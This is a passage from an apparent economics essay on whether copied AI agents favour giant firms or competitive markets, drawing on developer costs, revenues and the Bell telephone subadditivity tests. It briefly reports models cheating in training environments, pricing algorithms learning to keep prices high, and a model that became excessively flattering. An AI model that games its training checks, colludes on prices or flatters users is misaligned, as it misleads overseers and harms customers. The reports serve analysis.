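If headquarters can follow five of the ten cafés, coordination has to make a manager's effort about two and a half times as valuable. If it can follow all ten, an increase of about 24% is enough. For a large chain, the condition is close to λ > (N/K)(1 + α), so the chain can grow as fast as K does. If λ is 1.5, α is 0.2 and headquarters can follow 1,000 cafés, the condition holds for chains of up to about 1,250.

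The chief executive Patel describes, whose attention grows with the number of chips, amounts to a K that the firm can buy. But K is free in the model, and at a cost near $100 billion a year, a firm would have to weigh the gain from coordination against the computing bill. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also assume, for simplicity, that λ is the same however many cafés headquarters coordinates. Two chains of 500 cafés therefore do about as well as one chain of 1,000, provided each can process all of its own. The model does predict larger firms, because chains replace independent cafés, but λ would have to keep rising with size for one chain to replace all the others.

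The model fits copied agents only loosely, because it leaves ovens with a manager to make her work harder, and an agent doesn't need that reward. If agents managed the cafés, α would matter much less, and the threshold would be close to 1 for any headquarters that could process the whole chain. That favours the centre more strongly than the table suggests.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig still expect some decisions to stay local even if AI makes all of them. Contracts between machines would not cover every event, so the agent on the spot may need the right to decide. Signals also take time, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. Where people remain involved, they may know more than AI about cases that seldom or never appear in its training data. Laws that require a human doctor or pilot would also keep some decisions away from headquarters.

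### What could still limit a giant firm

Patel doubts that copied agents must lead to one giant firm, because a company's internal plans can drift from what customers want without anyone inside noticing. He thinks profits and losses in a market provide a slow but unbiased check. He imagines the firm copying this check internally by giving more capital and computing power to its best-performing departments. That works as long as someone can measure how the departments perform, which is easiest when they sell to outside customers.

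Klein prefers a related explanation for the limits of firms, from Ludwig von Mises's case against socialism. Mises argued that machines and factories have no real market prices unless private owners trade them, so a planner can't tell which use of them is best. A conglomerate that made all the world's AI chips and used every one itself would have the same problem. It could estimate what a chip was worth to each of its businesses, but it would have no outside price to check those estimates against.

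Better management, even by an AI chief executive, doesn't solve this problem because the missing information doesn't exist. But the problem arises only when a firm has taken over most of a market, so it doesn't stop firms from growing much larger than they are today.

The principal-agent problem may also move instead of disappearing, and Patel expects it to get worse between the firm and its shareholders. The chief executive would know everything that happens in the company, while the shareholders would still know roughly nothing, in his view. They would have little basis for judging whether a $10 billion plan served their interests. If investors became reluctant to trust such a firm with more money, its size would depend on how well its owners could supervise it, and copying managers doesn't help with that.

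Copies also make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh worry about this for the whole economy and point to the crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped about $1 trillion off share prices in 15 minutes. A single firm faces the same risk. If an accounting agent misreads a common tax rule, all 10,000 copies get it wrong for every client on the same day, whereas 10,000 human accountants would mostly misread different rules.

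A company with 5% of each of a hundred markets might be among the largest in the world, yet it would have little market power, because customers could leave if it raised prices. If four conglomerates each worked in the same hundred industries, buyers in each industry would have four suppliers, which is more than some industries have now. Those four might not compete hard, though. Hadfield and Koh describe experiments in which independent pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level.

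A giant firm made of copies might also be easier to split than a human one. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history explicitly not meant as a prediction, automated firms drift towards conglomerates because the biggest companies have the most data on which management practices work. Regulators then break up the monopolies, usually with less loss of efficiency than in the human era. One plausible reason is that both halves of an automated company could keep the same agents, whereas a human company's best manager can go to only one half.

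## The view that copying keeps markets competitive

A firm that runs a million copies of a good accounting agent has a large advantage over firms that employ people, but not over a rival that runs a million copies of the same agent or one nearly as good. Some scholars therefore expect copying to keep markets competitive. Goldstein and Salib argue this for the developers that sell AI models, and the economist Avi Goldfarb makes a similar case for the firms that use them.

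### Training costs and full factories

Goldstein and Salib compare the cost of training a model with the size of the market for it. They roughly estimate that OpenAI spent perhaps $1 billion training GPT-5, and that in 2025 it spent about $5 billion running its models and received over $13 billion from customers. If one company's customers can cover the training cost several times over in a year, that cost shouldn't keep competitors out of the market.

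However, the fixed cost also includes the experiments that lead up to a training run and those that fail. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organization Epoch AI, cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. The ratio is much less favorable when this spending is counted.

Goldstein and Salib also consider what happens once their ping-pong factory is full. If the world wants more balls, a second firm may be able to build the next factory more cheaply than the first firm could. They note that airlines and power plants looked like natural monopolies for the same reason and turned out not to be. AI developers run out of capacity quickly, since every working agent occupies chips. If the next billion tasks need a new data centre, it may cost about the same whoever builds it, so the only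 cost a second developer would duplicate is training.

### Following the leader

Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that this duplication is cheap for a developer willing to wait, a strategy known as fast following. Their first reason is that researchers keep finding more efficient training methods, which by one estimate halve the cost of reaching a given level of capability every eight months. The Chinese developer DeepSeek said in late 2024 that it had trained a model better than GPT-4 for about a twentieth of GPT-4's cost. Critics objected that this figure left out the cost of the research behind the method. Goldstein and Salib reply that DeepSeek has now done that research and published it, so the next developer doesn't have to pay for it.

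The second reason, which would hold even if methods stopped improving, is that capability rises slowly with training compute, following a power law with a small exponent. Suppose the exponent is 0.1, an invented figure. Doubling a model's capability then takes 1,024 times as much compute. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still gets 79% of the leader's capability, and one with a hundredth gets 63%.

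How much those missing points matter depends on the task. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a 100-step task without error about 37% of the time, compared with 13% for an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time. Customers who ask single questions would barely notice the difference, but those who want an agent to work alone all day have more reason to pay for the leader's model, at least until a follower reaches 99% too.

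Goldstein and Salib compare AI with a railway. They imagine that the cost of laying track in the nineteenth century had halved every eight months. If the first company had spent £64 million on its line, a second could have laid the same line four years later for £1 million. The second line would still be a waste, because the first company could have carried everyone, so the market would still meet the definition of a natural monopoly. But the waste would be only £1 million, and slightly better trains or a more convenient timetable would make up for it.

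The falling cost of entry also limits what the first company can charge. After four years, a rival needs to earn very little above running costs to recover its £1 million, so the first company can't keep prices high for long without attracting competition. It has to recover most of its £64 million in the early years. Goldstein and Salib think AI developers are in this position, able to charge monopoly prices only briefly for whatever only the newest model can do. They think these temporary profits are useful because they fund the next advance, which is partly why they advise governments to leave the industry alone for now.

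The comparison works best for customers who are content with a fixed level of quality, as railway passengers might be. The essay also cites an estimate that the cost of training the largest models was doubling every eight months. Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on one model and $2 billion on the next, eight months later. By then a follower can match the first model for $500 million. After another eight months, the leader spends $4 billion on a third model and the follower spends $1 billion to match the second. The follower always spends a quarter as much as the leader, but its spending also doubles every eight months. Duplication therefore becomes trivial only where customers stop asking for better models.

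Developers have nonetheless entered the market and caught up. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and had more money and computing power than any startup. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it, although both relied on investment from large technology companies. The OECD finds that the number of developers offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight in about three years.

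### Training environments and user data

Narechania's argument about data depends on the assumption that models improve mainly by training on more text, including text from their users. Goldstein and Salib think that stopped being true in late 2024, when developers turned to reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer is easy to check, such as one in mathematics. Training then makes the model slightly more likely to reason as it did in the correct attempts. A developer with few users can do this as well as one with many, if it has good problems.

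It also needs somewhere for the model to practise. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the business, describe imitations of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal in which an agent clicks, types and searches, and a program scores the result. Writing a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. The hard part is preventing the model from cheating, for example by looking up the fix for a software bug in a later version of the code.

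Many independent companies build these environments and sell them to several developers at once. This supports Goldstein and Salib, since a newcomer can buy much of what the leader trains on. But a developer can also pay four to five times as much to be the only buyer, which roughly makes up for the seller's lost sales to three or four other customers. The developer with the largest revenue can most easily afford this.

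Goldstein and Salib also doubt that more user data always helps. In 2025 OpenAI found that one of its models had become excessively flattering, which Goldstein and Salib take as a sign that too much training on users' preferences makes a model worse. They are less sure about the value of user data for jobs that a computer can't simulate. An AI model might learn an electrician's work by watching through a camera and telling a person what to do. They ask whether that person would be a user supplying data or a teacher the developer pays.

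Barber and Denain note that Cursor, which makes a tool for programmers, can use its users' data to build training tasks. An accounting firm with 10,000 copied agents could do something similar with its clients' files, since it would know which tax returns the authorities had accepted. User data may therefore be more useful as a source of realistic problems with known answers than as text to imitate. Large firms would have more of these problems, although each additional file would probably help less, as with other data.

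### Customers who want different models

Goldstein and Salib add that AI models differ. Some users find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and one may be better at mathematics and the other at writing code. Customers might then pay for both indefinitely, even if one is cheaper or better on average. No single firm could serve them all equally well, whatever its costs.

Usage data support part of this view. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) studies businesses buying models through Microsoft's cloud and through OpenRouter, a marketplace for hundreds of models. No model led in every use. Programmers chose models close to the best available, while people using AI for translation or role-play mostly chose much weaker ones. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025.

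Most of the firms that used several models, however, put over 90% of their usage on one. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were trying out the others. The data miss firms that buy one model through a marketplace and another directly from its developer, so they may understate how many firms divide their work. Still, the typical business seems to settle on one supplier, though not all choose the same one. That is enough to keep several developers in the market, but their customers don't shop around much.

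Open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, reach about 90% of the performance of closed models at release and cost 87% less to run, according to research that MIT Sloan describes. Yet closed models still process nearly 80% of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter's study *State of AI* (2026) concludes that models are "not yet a commodity" because many users pay more for quality or reliability.

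These preferences make monopoly less likely, but they also weaken the argument that competition will push prices down to cost. A customer who strongly prefers Claude will keep buying it after a price rise. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, describes a pricing model in which cheap open-weight models win the customers who value AI least and force premium developers to cut prices for those in the middle. The customers who value AI most stay with the premium models.

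### Four large firms in 2045

Market power and size are different things, and Goldstein and Salib use an imagined future to separate them. World output is about $110 trillion a year today. They suppose that AI raises growth to 10% a year for twenty years, a rate that South Korea and China have reached in recent decades, and put output in 2045 at $672 trillion. (That figure fits a starting point of $100 trillion. From $110 trillion, the result would be about $740 trillion.)

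In their scenario, the four leading AI companies have automated about 6% of this economy, and each has $10 trillion in annual revenue, about 15 times that of Walmart or Amazon today. Competition among them, and from fast followers, keeps prices barely above the cost of energy and computing. Their profit margins are about 1%, like those of American grocery stores, so each makes $100 billion a year in profit. That would be among the largest company profits today, but only 0.015% of world output in 2045.

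Almost all the gains then go to other people. Investors who paid for AI development earn poor returns while the rest of the economy grows nearly sevenfold, and Goldstein and Salib think wealth inequality could fall as a result. They offer this as one plausible outcome among many, chosen because it is surprising. The four companies would still be immensely powerful because they would do much of the world's work.

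The result depends heavily on the 1% margin. If customers' attachment to particular models allowed a margin of 20%, the same four companies would together make $8 trillion a year, about 1.2% of world output. Goldstein and Salib's own argument about differentiated products makes the higher margin easier to believe. A 1% margin would also leave little to pay for training the next model, and investors may hesitate to fund it after twenty years of poor returns.

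### Know-how that leaves headquarters

Goldstein and Salib's argument covers only the companies that sell models. Even if those companies compete, one giant firm could still dominate an industry that uses the models, such as accounting. Goldfarb addresses this in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* by replying to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, whose café model predicted that headquarters would take over from local managers as AI made the managers' knowledge easy to transfer. Goldfarb names three forces that could work in the opposite direction.

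Knowledge can also move out of large firms to independent businesses. A franchise's manual often already covers the local work. Much of the know-how that is hard to write down concerns marketing and supply chains, and is held by staff at headquarters. With a capable AI model, a restaurant owner could forecast demand, manage stock and analyze customers without belonging to a chain.

In the café model, this raises α, the share of a manager's effort that pays off without headquarters. With two cafés, central ownership was sure to be better if the gain from coordination, λ, exceeded 1 + 3α. If AI raises α from 0.2 to 0.8, that threshold rises from 1.6 to 3.4. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can have this effect when headquarters' own knowledge becomes transferable, but they expect central ownership to remain more attractive where coordination matters a lot. Since α can't exceed 1, a coordination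 gain above 4 favours headquarters however capable the café owner becomes.

Goldfarb's second force is that one person with AI may do work that used to need a department. In an experiment Goldfarb cites, individuals using AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. Competing with a large firm is harder, because the large firm has AI too. But small firms can rent some of what they lack. Sellers on Shopify and Amazon's marketplace already rent the logistics, payments and data analysis that only large retailers once had, and they still decide what to sell. AI agents could make it easier to buy other services this way. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting, though they also warn of congestion and of prices that are harder to compare.

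Early evidence from China fits this. *AI as "Co-founder"* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2025) divides the country into cells of about 5 square kilometres and compares registrations of new firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, cells where organizations had filed AI patents in the 2010s gained about five more new firms per quarter than other cells in the same city. That adds up to some 51,000 a quarter, or 6% of all new firms in the country. The whole increase came from small firms, while registrations of larger ones fell. The effect largely disappeared when the paper used other kinds of patents instead.

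The study counts how many firms people started, so it can't show how many survived or how much of the market they gained. Its data also end in 2024, when AI could draft a business plan or marketing copy but couldn't do much of a firm's work by itself. Even if small firms can enter a market more easily, a few large ones could still take most of the sales.

The third force is the speed of adoption. Goldfarb expects AI to spread quickly, as personal computers and mobile phones did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. But the OECD's *AI adoption by small and medium-sized enterprises* (2025) reports that 40% of large firms in its member countries use AI, compared with 11.9% of small ones. Small firms may catch up, since almost all of them can afford a subscription, but a large firm that reorganizes its work around agents several years earlier could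 permanently win customers from them.

Goldfarb acknowledges that decentralization would also have drawbacks, because cheap access to powerful AI would help people who want to mount cyberattacks, spread misinformation or build weapons.

### Access to the agents

These arguments all assume that rivals can get agents about as good as the leader's. If two accounting firms rent the same agent at the same price, each can take on a million new clients, and neither gains an advantage over the other from copying. Goldfarb says explicitly that decentralization depends on widespread access, and expects competition between developers and open-weight models to help provide it.

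Suppose instead that a developer opens its own accounting firm and keeps its newest agent for itself. Everyone else can rent last year's agent, which does a tax return for $1, while the developer's agent does it for 70 cents. A year later, rivals can also do a return for 70 cents, but the developer's cost has fallen to 49 cents. The developer can charge 99 cents in the first year and 69 cents in the second, and win nearly every client in both years.

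In this example, fast following forces the price down every year, but it doesn't stop the developer from taking almost the whole market. Evidence that followers are close behind is therefore stronger evidence against monopoly prices than against a giant firm. The developer's hold on the market weakens only when further improvements stop lowering its costs, or when clients care about something other than price.

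The OECD lists selective access to the most capable models as a risk to competition, and thinks it could favour large established firms in fields such as cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. It also notes that agents use far more computing per task than chatbots do. The cost of getting work done with AI could therefore rise, even though the OECD's quality-adjusted index of model prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A small firm might then be allowed to rent the best agent but be unable to pay for enough copies of it.

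Chips and cloud computing matter for the same reason, but Goldstein and Salib leave them out because those markets mostly existed before modern AI and other scholars have studied them at length. They also set aside vertical integration because its effects on market power are hard to predict. The legal scholar Barnett (2026) examines vertical integration and criticizes theories that companies will use a monopoly in one part of the AI industry to gain another.

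Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that a company elsewhere in the supply chain could capture the gains in their 2045 scenario. If the four AI companies competed away their profits but all bought chips from one supplier, that supplier could raise its prices and take much of the benefit. The four companies would pass the higher cost on to everyone who used their agents.

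## Whether one firm can run all the agents more cheaply than two

A supplier of copied agents pays once to develop them and then for every hour they work. Let F be the cost of developing an agent, c the cost of the computing power that one copy uses in an hour of work, and Q the number of agent-hours that customers buy. One firm's total cost is

C(Q) = F + cQ

and two firms together spend 2F + cQ, however they divide the hours.

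Suppose F is $10 billion and c is $1. For 5 billion hours, about a year's work for 2.5 million full-time employees, one firm spends $15 billion and two spend $25 billion, two-thirds more. For a trillion hours, about a year's work for 500 million employees, one firm spends $1,010 billion and two spend $1,020 billion, 1% more. The second firm adds $10 billion of waste in both cases. As with the water company, the cost is subadditive at every size, but duplication matters less as the workforce grows. At a trillion hours, a rival would make up for the waste if its presence made each hour of work worth one cent more to customers.

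*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026), a theoretical paper on service firms that replace staff with AI, uses the same cost function for the developer that supplies them. In its model, the developer trains an agent only if it expects the total margin over the agent's life to cover the cost of training. At 5 billion hours of use, one firm therefore has to charge $3 an hour, and two firms that split those hours equally have to charge $5. At a trillion hours, the prices are $1.01 and $1.02.

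A second firm raises total cost by F/(F + cQ), the share of a single firm's costs that goes to development. This percentage rises as inference gets cheaper, if customers buy the same number of hours. If c fell to 10 cents, a trillion hours would cost one firm $110 billion and two firms $120 billion, or 9% more. Chatterji and colleagues describe advanced AI as an input with a high fixed cost and a very low or zero marginal cost. If c were zero, a second firm would double the total. But customers would probably buy more hours at a lower price. If they bought ten times as many at 10 cents, running costs would return to $1 trillion and a second firm would again add 1%.

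The formula also treats development as a single expense, when a developer has to replace its agents often. Azhar (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models six months old or less. Suppose customers buy a trillion hours over ten years and a developer needs a new $10 billion agent every six months. A single firm would develop twenty agents, sell about 50 billion hours of each, and spend $1,200 billion in total. Two firms that each develop their own agents would together spend $1,400 billion, or 17% more. The relevant Q is the work an agent does before its successor replaces it, which may be far less than the total work agents do.

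### What developers spend now

F depends on what counts as development. Matsuoka (2026), in *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, puts the cost of one frontier training run at about $1.5 billion in 2026. Barber and Denain cite a projection of $19 billion for all of OpenAI's research computing that year. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, estimate that OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year in August. The training run equals 1.4% of that revenue, and OpenAI's research computing equals 18%. A second developer can avoid much of the research cost only if it can copy the results.

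Company accounts give a better view of the total. Anthropic filed a prospectus for a share sale in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) compares that expense, which covers the first half of the year, with revenue of $16.286 billion. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives the second-quarter figures, and subtracting them from the first-half totals gives the first quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives revenue and margin for the third quarter, and *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You) gives compute for that quarter. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives the first-half margins.

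| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.40 | −13% |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | 19% |
| Third quarter | $16.8 billion | nearly $10 billion | about $1.70 | 11% |

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. But since the spring, its revenue has covered research and training as well as running costs, at least on a measure that leaves out share-based pay and charitable donations. Anthropic did this while competing with OpenAI and Google, so one firm can fund a full development program without having a monopoly.

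OpenAI is still far from profitable, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the quarter's growth to new models, aggressive price cuts and a focus on agents. But Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts the quarter's operating loss at over $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion the quarter before, which implies costs of about $21 billion. In 2025, OpenAI spent $34 billion and earned $13 billion, according to press reports collected in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. If Goldstein and Salib's rough figure of $5 billion for running the models is right, most of that spending went on other things, including research. The losses are consistent with a market that has room for only one developer, but also with a company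 that is building ahead of its sales, since OpenAI's revenue has almost tripled in a year.

The compute totals combine training with inference, and the case for a natural monopoly depends on how much goes to each. In the third quarter, customers paid Anthropic and OpenAI a combined total of about $27 billion. If a tenth of Anthropic's compute spending went on development, a second developer that matched that development spending would duplicate about $1 billion a quarter, or 4% of what those customers paid. The duplicated spending would be $5 billion, or 19%, if the share were half, and 30% if it were four-fifths.

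Contracts for computing power create costs that are fixed in the sense that a firm can't escape them, but a second firm wouldn't necessarily have to duplicate them. Tully counts $630 billion of these contracts in Anthropic's prospectus, of which 70% by value are non-cancellable, and Mowshowitz puts the company's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic must pay for the non-cancellable capacity even if nobody buys its agents' time. But two firms that each served half the customers could each reserve half the chips, for the same total cost.

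The price of inference gives a rough idea of c. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) tracks prices per token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020, and by February 2025 Google charged 10 cents for a much better model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for cheap models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, though individual prices scatter widely around these trends. The most expensive models follow no steady trend, because developers keep releasing new ones that reason at greater length. If an agent reads two million tokens in an hour of work, that reading costs 20 cents at Gemini 2.0 Flash's price and $20 at the $10 per million that Du lists for OpenAI's o3.

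These prices include the developer's markup, so they can overstate c considerably. When DeepSeek introduced its reasoning model R1 at 55 cents per million tokens, OpenAI was charging $15 for o1, and Du attributes the difference to market power. The cost is also falling by physical measures. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates for Epoch AI that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power can support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier.

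### When development costs grow with the market

The example of a trillion hours assumes that F stays at $10 billion. The economist John Sutton, who studied advertising in the food and drink industries, argued that firms often choose their fixed costs. In a market worth $10 billion, a developer wouldn't spend an extra $5 billion to make its agent slightly better. In a market worth $1 trillion, it would if the better agent attracted another 1% of customers. Its rivals then have to spend more too or lose business. Economists call this spending an endogenous sunk cost. Because it rises with the size of the market, a larger market doesn't necessarily support more firms. If each developer's development cost is a fifth of what a lone supplier would spend on running all the agents, a second developer adds 17% to the total cost at any market size.

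Sutton's result depends on customers moving to whoever has the better product. It also makes one firm harder to compare with two, because subadditivity concerns the cost of producing the same output. Suppose two rivals each spend $30 billion to outdo each other, while a monopolist would have spent $10 billion. Some of the extra $50 billion gives customers a better agent. A test for natural monopoly would therefore have to compare the rivals' $60 billion with what one firm would spend to produce an equally good agent.

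Development spending can also grow with the market without any rivalry, as it does in Epoch AI's model of the trade between training and inference compute. Call the rate of that trade a, since c here is the cost of an hour. A firm that minimizes its compute spends a/(1 + a) of it on training, and splitting the market between two equal firms multiplies total compute by 2^(a/(1 + a)). Epoch AI's uncertain central figure for a is about 1, and the penalty for having two firms is much smaller at lower rates:

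| Rate of the trade (a) | Training's share of compute | Extra compute with two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 26% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 7% |

Even at the lowest of these rates, the waste doesn't shrink as the market grows, whereas it does when F is constant. The middle column can also be used to estimate a from a developer's accounts, if the developer trains mainly to make its agents cheaper to run. But much training makes agents more capable instead, so an estimate based on training's share of compute would probably be too high.

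Du finds that models that cost more to train also tend to cost more to use. A 1% higher training cost goes with a 0.43% higher price, and Du takes this less-than-proportional increase as a sign that developers spread training costs over many users. The finding does not contradict the tradeoff in which more training makes inference cheaper, because that tradeoff holds the quality of the work constant, while Du compares models of different quality. The estimate rests on 18 models and is only marginally significant.

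Matsuoka projects that a frontier training run will cost between $18 billion and $38 billion by 2030, depending mainly on whether the present shortage of memory chips ends. The cost would then grow by a factor of 1.9 to 2.2 a year. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster. It tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and rose another 3.5 times in the first eight months of 2026, according to You and Bye. If both trends continued, the cost of a single training run would become trivial relative to the market.

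Total compute spending, by contrast, has grown roughly in step with revenue, about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. This is consistent with Sutton's account, but equally consistent with a constant F and running costs that rise with sales, so we can't tell from the totals which explanation is right.

### Several occupations

An agent that can do accounting may need further training before it can draft contracts. Suppose the general model costs $6 billion and preparing it for each of twenty occupations costs $200 million, which again makes F $10 billion. Customers buy 5 billion hours, which cost $1 an hour to run. One firm spends $15 billion. Two firms that each cover all twenty occupations spend $25 billion, or 67% more. If they cover ten different occupations each, they duplicate only the general model and spend $21 billion, or 40% more than one firm.

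Specialization therefore reduces the waste, by an amount that depends on the cost of adding an occupation. Barber and Denain found that a training task usually costs at most $2,000 to write. At that price, if an occupation needed ten thousand tasks, they would cost $20 million, and the tasks for all twenty occupations would cost less than a tenth as much as the general model. Two specialists would then save almost nothing by dividing the occupations between them. The economies of scope come almost entirely from the general model, which specialists can rent instead of training their own.

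### Costs that fall with use

So far c has been the same for small and large firms, but it could be lower for a large firm if copies learn from their work. Suppose the cost per hour falls by 10% each time the total hours worked by a firm's copies double, perhaps because they learn to reach the same result in fewer steps. If one firm does a trillion hours at an average cost of $1, two firms that split the hours each have half the experience, and their average cost is about $1.11. Including development, one firm spends $1,010 billion and two spend $1,131 billion, or 12% more. Unlike the waste from duplicated training, the waste from divided experience grows with the number of hours.

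Learning from experience makes one firm cheaper than two only if each firm keeps what it learns. Du's breakdown attributes essentially all of the fall in token prices to software and model design, and none to cheaper hardware. DeepSeek, for example, published a design that activates 37 billion of a model's 671 billion parameters for each token, and any competitor can use it. If most savings spread this way, two firms lose little by dividing the hours of agent work. What an agent learns about a particular client's files is harder for a rival to copy, but it is less useful for other clients' work.

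A large firm may also use more of its chips' capacity. Matsuoka cites a study in which identical hardware produced a million output tokens for between 21 cents and $15.25, depending on utilization and how often requests arrived. Serving many customers smooths demand, because some are quiet while others are busy. A hypothetical firm that needs 100 chips on average might keep another 30 for surges in demand. If customers' surges are unrelated, the spare capacity a firm needs grows only with the square root of its size, so a firm a hundred times larger needs 10,000 chips and 300 spares. Two firms half that size need about 212 spares each, so together they need 1.2% more chips than the single large firm.

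The saving from pooling demand is large for small firms and almost zero for big ones. It is even smaller when customers are all busy at the same time, such as during office hours. A cloud provider that rents chips to several developers can also pool their demand, which further reduces a single developer's advantage.

### Chip shortages and limits on a single firm

Developers have to share a limited supply of chips. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which is slower than the growth in compute spending at OpenAI or Anthropic. A shortage limits two firms as much as one, because they need just as many chips to do the same work, so it raises c for both arrangements. If it doubled c to $2, 5 billion hours would cost one firm $20 billion and two firms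 $30 billion. The second firm would still waste $10 billion, although this would be 50% of the lone firm's bill instead of 67%.

A shortage can still affect firms unequally. Memory prices have risen so sharply that, by Matsuoka's estimate, a firm buying new chips in 2026 pays about 3.2 times as much to move a given amount of data as an incumbent using older chips it has already paid for. He expects the gap to narrow to about 1.9 times in 2027, then widen again as incumbents pay off newer chips.

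His comparison sets the full price of new chips against only the electricity and upkeep of old ones. But an incumbent that uses its old chips also gives up the rent it could charge for them. Matsuoka describes such a deal, in which xAI leased more than 200,000 chips to Anthropic for about $1.25 billion a month. Whoever owns old chips profits from the shortage, but the chips do the same work for either developer, so their age doesn't make it cheaper to have one developer than two. A developer that owns old chips could still keep rivals out by refusing to rent them.

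Limits that apply to each firm separately can end subadditivity. Suppose a firm's cost per hour rises by 2 cents for every 100 billion hours it runs. At 100 billion hours, one firm is still cheaper, spending $112 billion compared with $121 billion for two. At a trillion hours, one firm pays an extra 20 cents per hour and spends $1,210 billion, while two firms each pay an extra 10 cents per hour and together spend $1,120 billion. Two firms become cheaper above about 316 billion hours, where the savings from splitting the work equal the cost of developing a second agent.

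Financing could be one such limit, if lenders charged more as a single firm's debts grew. Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to hold back frontier computing soon. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $65 billion in May. Electricity can limit a single site, but a firm can build on many sites. The cost of managing and coordinating ever more agents is probably the most important possible limit, and the least understood.

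### How economists tested the telephone monopoly

Economists have tried to settle this kind of question with data. Until 1984 the Bell System, owned by AT&T, provided most local and long-distance telephone service in the United States. The Justice Department sued to break it up and commissioned economic studies for its case. If Bell was a natural monopoly, breaking it up would raise the cost of the whole network.

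In *A Test for Subadditivity of the Cost Function* (1984), David Evans and James Heckman used Bell's records from 1947 to 1977. They fitted a formula, known as a translog, that predicts total cost from the volume of local and long-distance calls, the prices of capital, labour and materials, and an index of technology. The formula allows each of these to change the effect of the others, so it can show either economies or diseconomies of scale. For each year, they split Bell's actual calls between two imaginary firms in many different ways and added up the two firms' predicted costs.

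Suppose, with invented numbers, that the formula puts Bell's cost for a year at 100, the cost of an equal split at 104, and the cost of a split that gives one firm most of the long-distance calls at 97. The 97 would be enough to show that Bell wasn't a natural monopoly, because subadditivity requires one firm to be cheaper than every possible division. Evans and Heckman allowed only splits in which each imaginary firm was at least as large as Bell in its smallest year, so that they didn't have to estimate costs for firms unlike any in the data. This left 20 years in which Bell was big enough to divide. Because a cheaper split might lie outside the range they examined, the test can refute a natural monopoly but can't prove one.

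Evans and Heckman rejected the hypothesis that Bell was a natural monopoly, using a standard statistical regression, which estimates typical costs. In *More on Breaking Up Bell*, Charnes, Cooper and Sueyoshi (1988) fitted the same formula to the same data and reversed the result in all 20 years. They used goal programming, which finds the closest fit that obeys a set of conditions, to estimate the lowest cost Bell could have achieved. Their method did not include tests of statistical significance, so it was hard to judge how much confidence the reversal deserved.

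Both sides had little data. The formula had 32 unknown numbers, more than there were years of data, so Evans and Heckman reduced them to 21 by imposing conditions from economic theory, such as that doubling the price of every input doubles the total cost. Their own tests "resoundingly" rejected two of the conditions, but they kept them, as other researchers did. Charnes and colleagues also found errors in the data, but used the uncorrected figures so that their analysis would differ from Evans and Heckman's only in method.

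Their graphs also show that Bell's output, costs and technology all rose smoothly together. If the cost of a call falls in a year when the network grows and the equipment improves, researchers can't tell from the records alone which change caused it. Other economists later refitted the Bell data with different formulas, and several concluded that Bell had been a natural monopoly after all. The translog can also give nonsensical results, such as a negative cost for an extra call, when researchers apply it to firms unlike those in the data.

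*A subadditivity test for the cost function of the principal European railways* applies Evans and Heckman's test to several companies. Comparing companies in the same year helps separate the effect of size from that of technical progress, because larger companies don't necessarily have newer technology.

### The data a test would need

AI developers' records would have a worse version of Bell's problem. Usage, chips and training methods were all changing during the 600-fold fall in token prices that Du reports, so a simple comparison of cost and volume over time would attribute savings from better software to scale. But quarterly reports from five developers over three years would provide 60 observations, compared with Bell's 31, and would cover large and small firms at the same dates.

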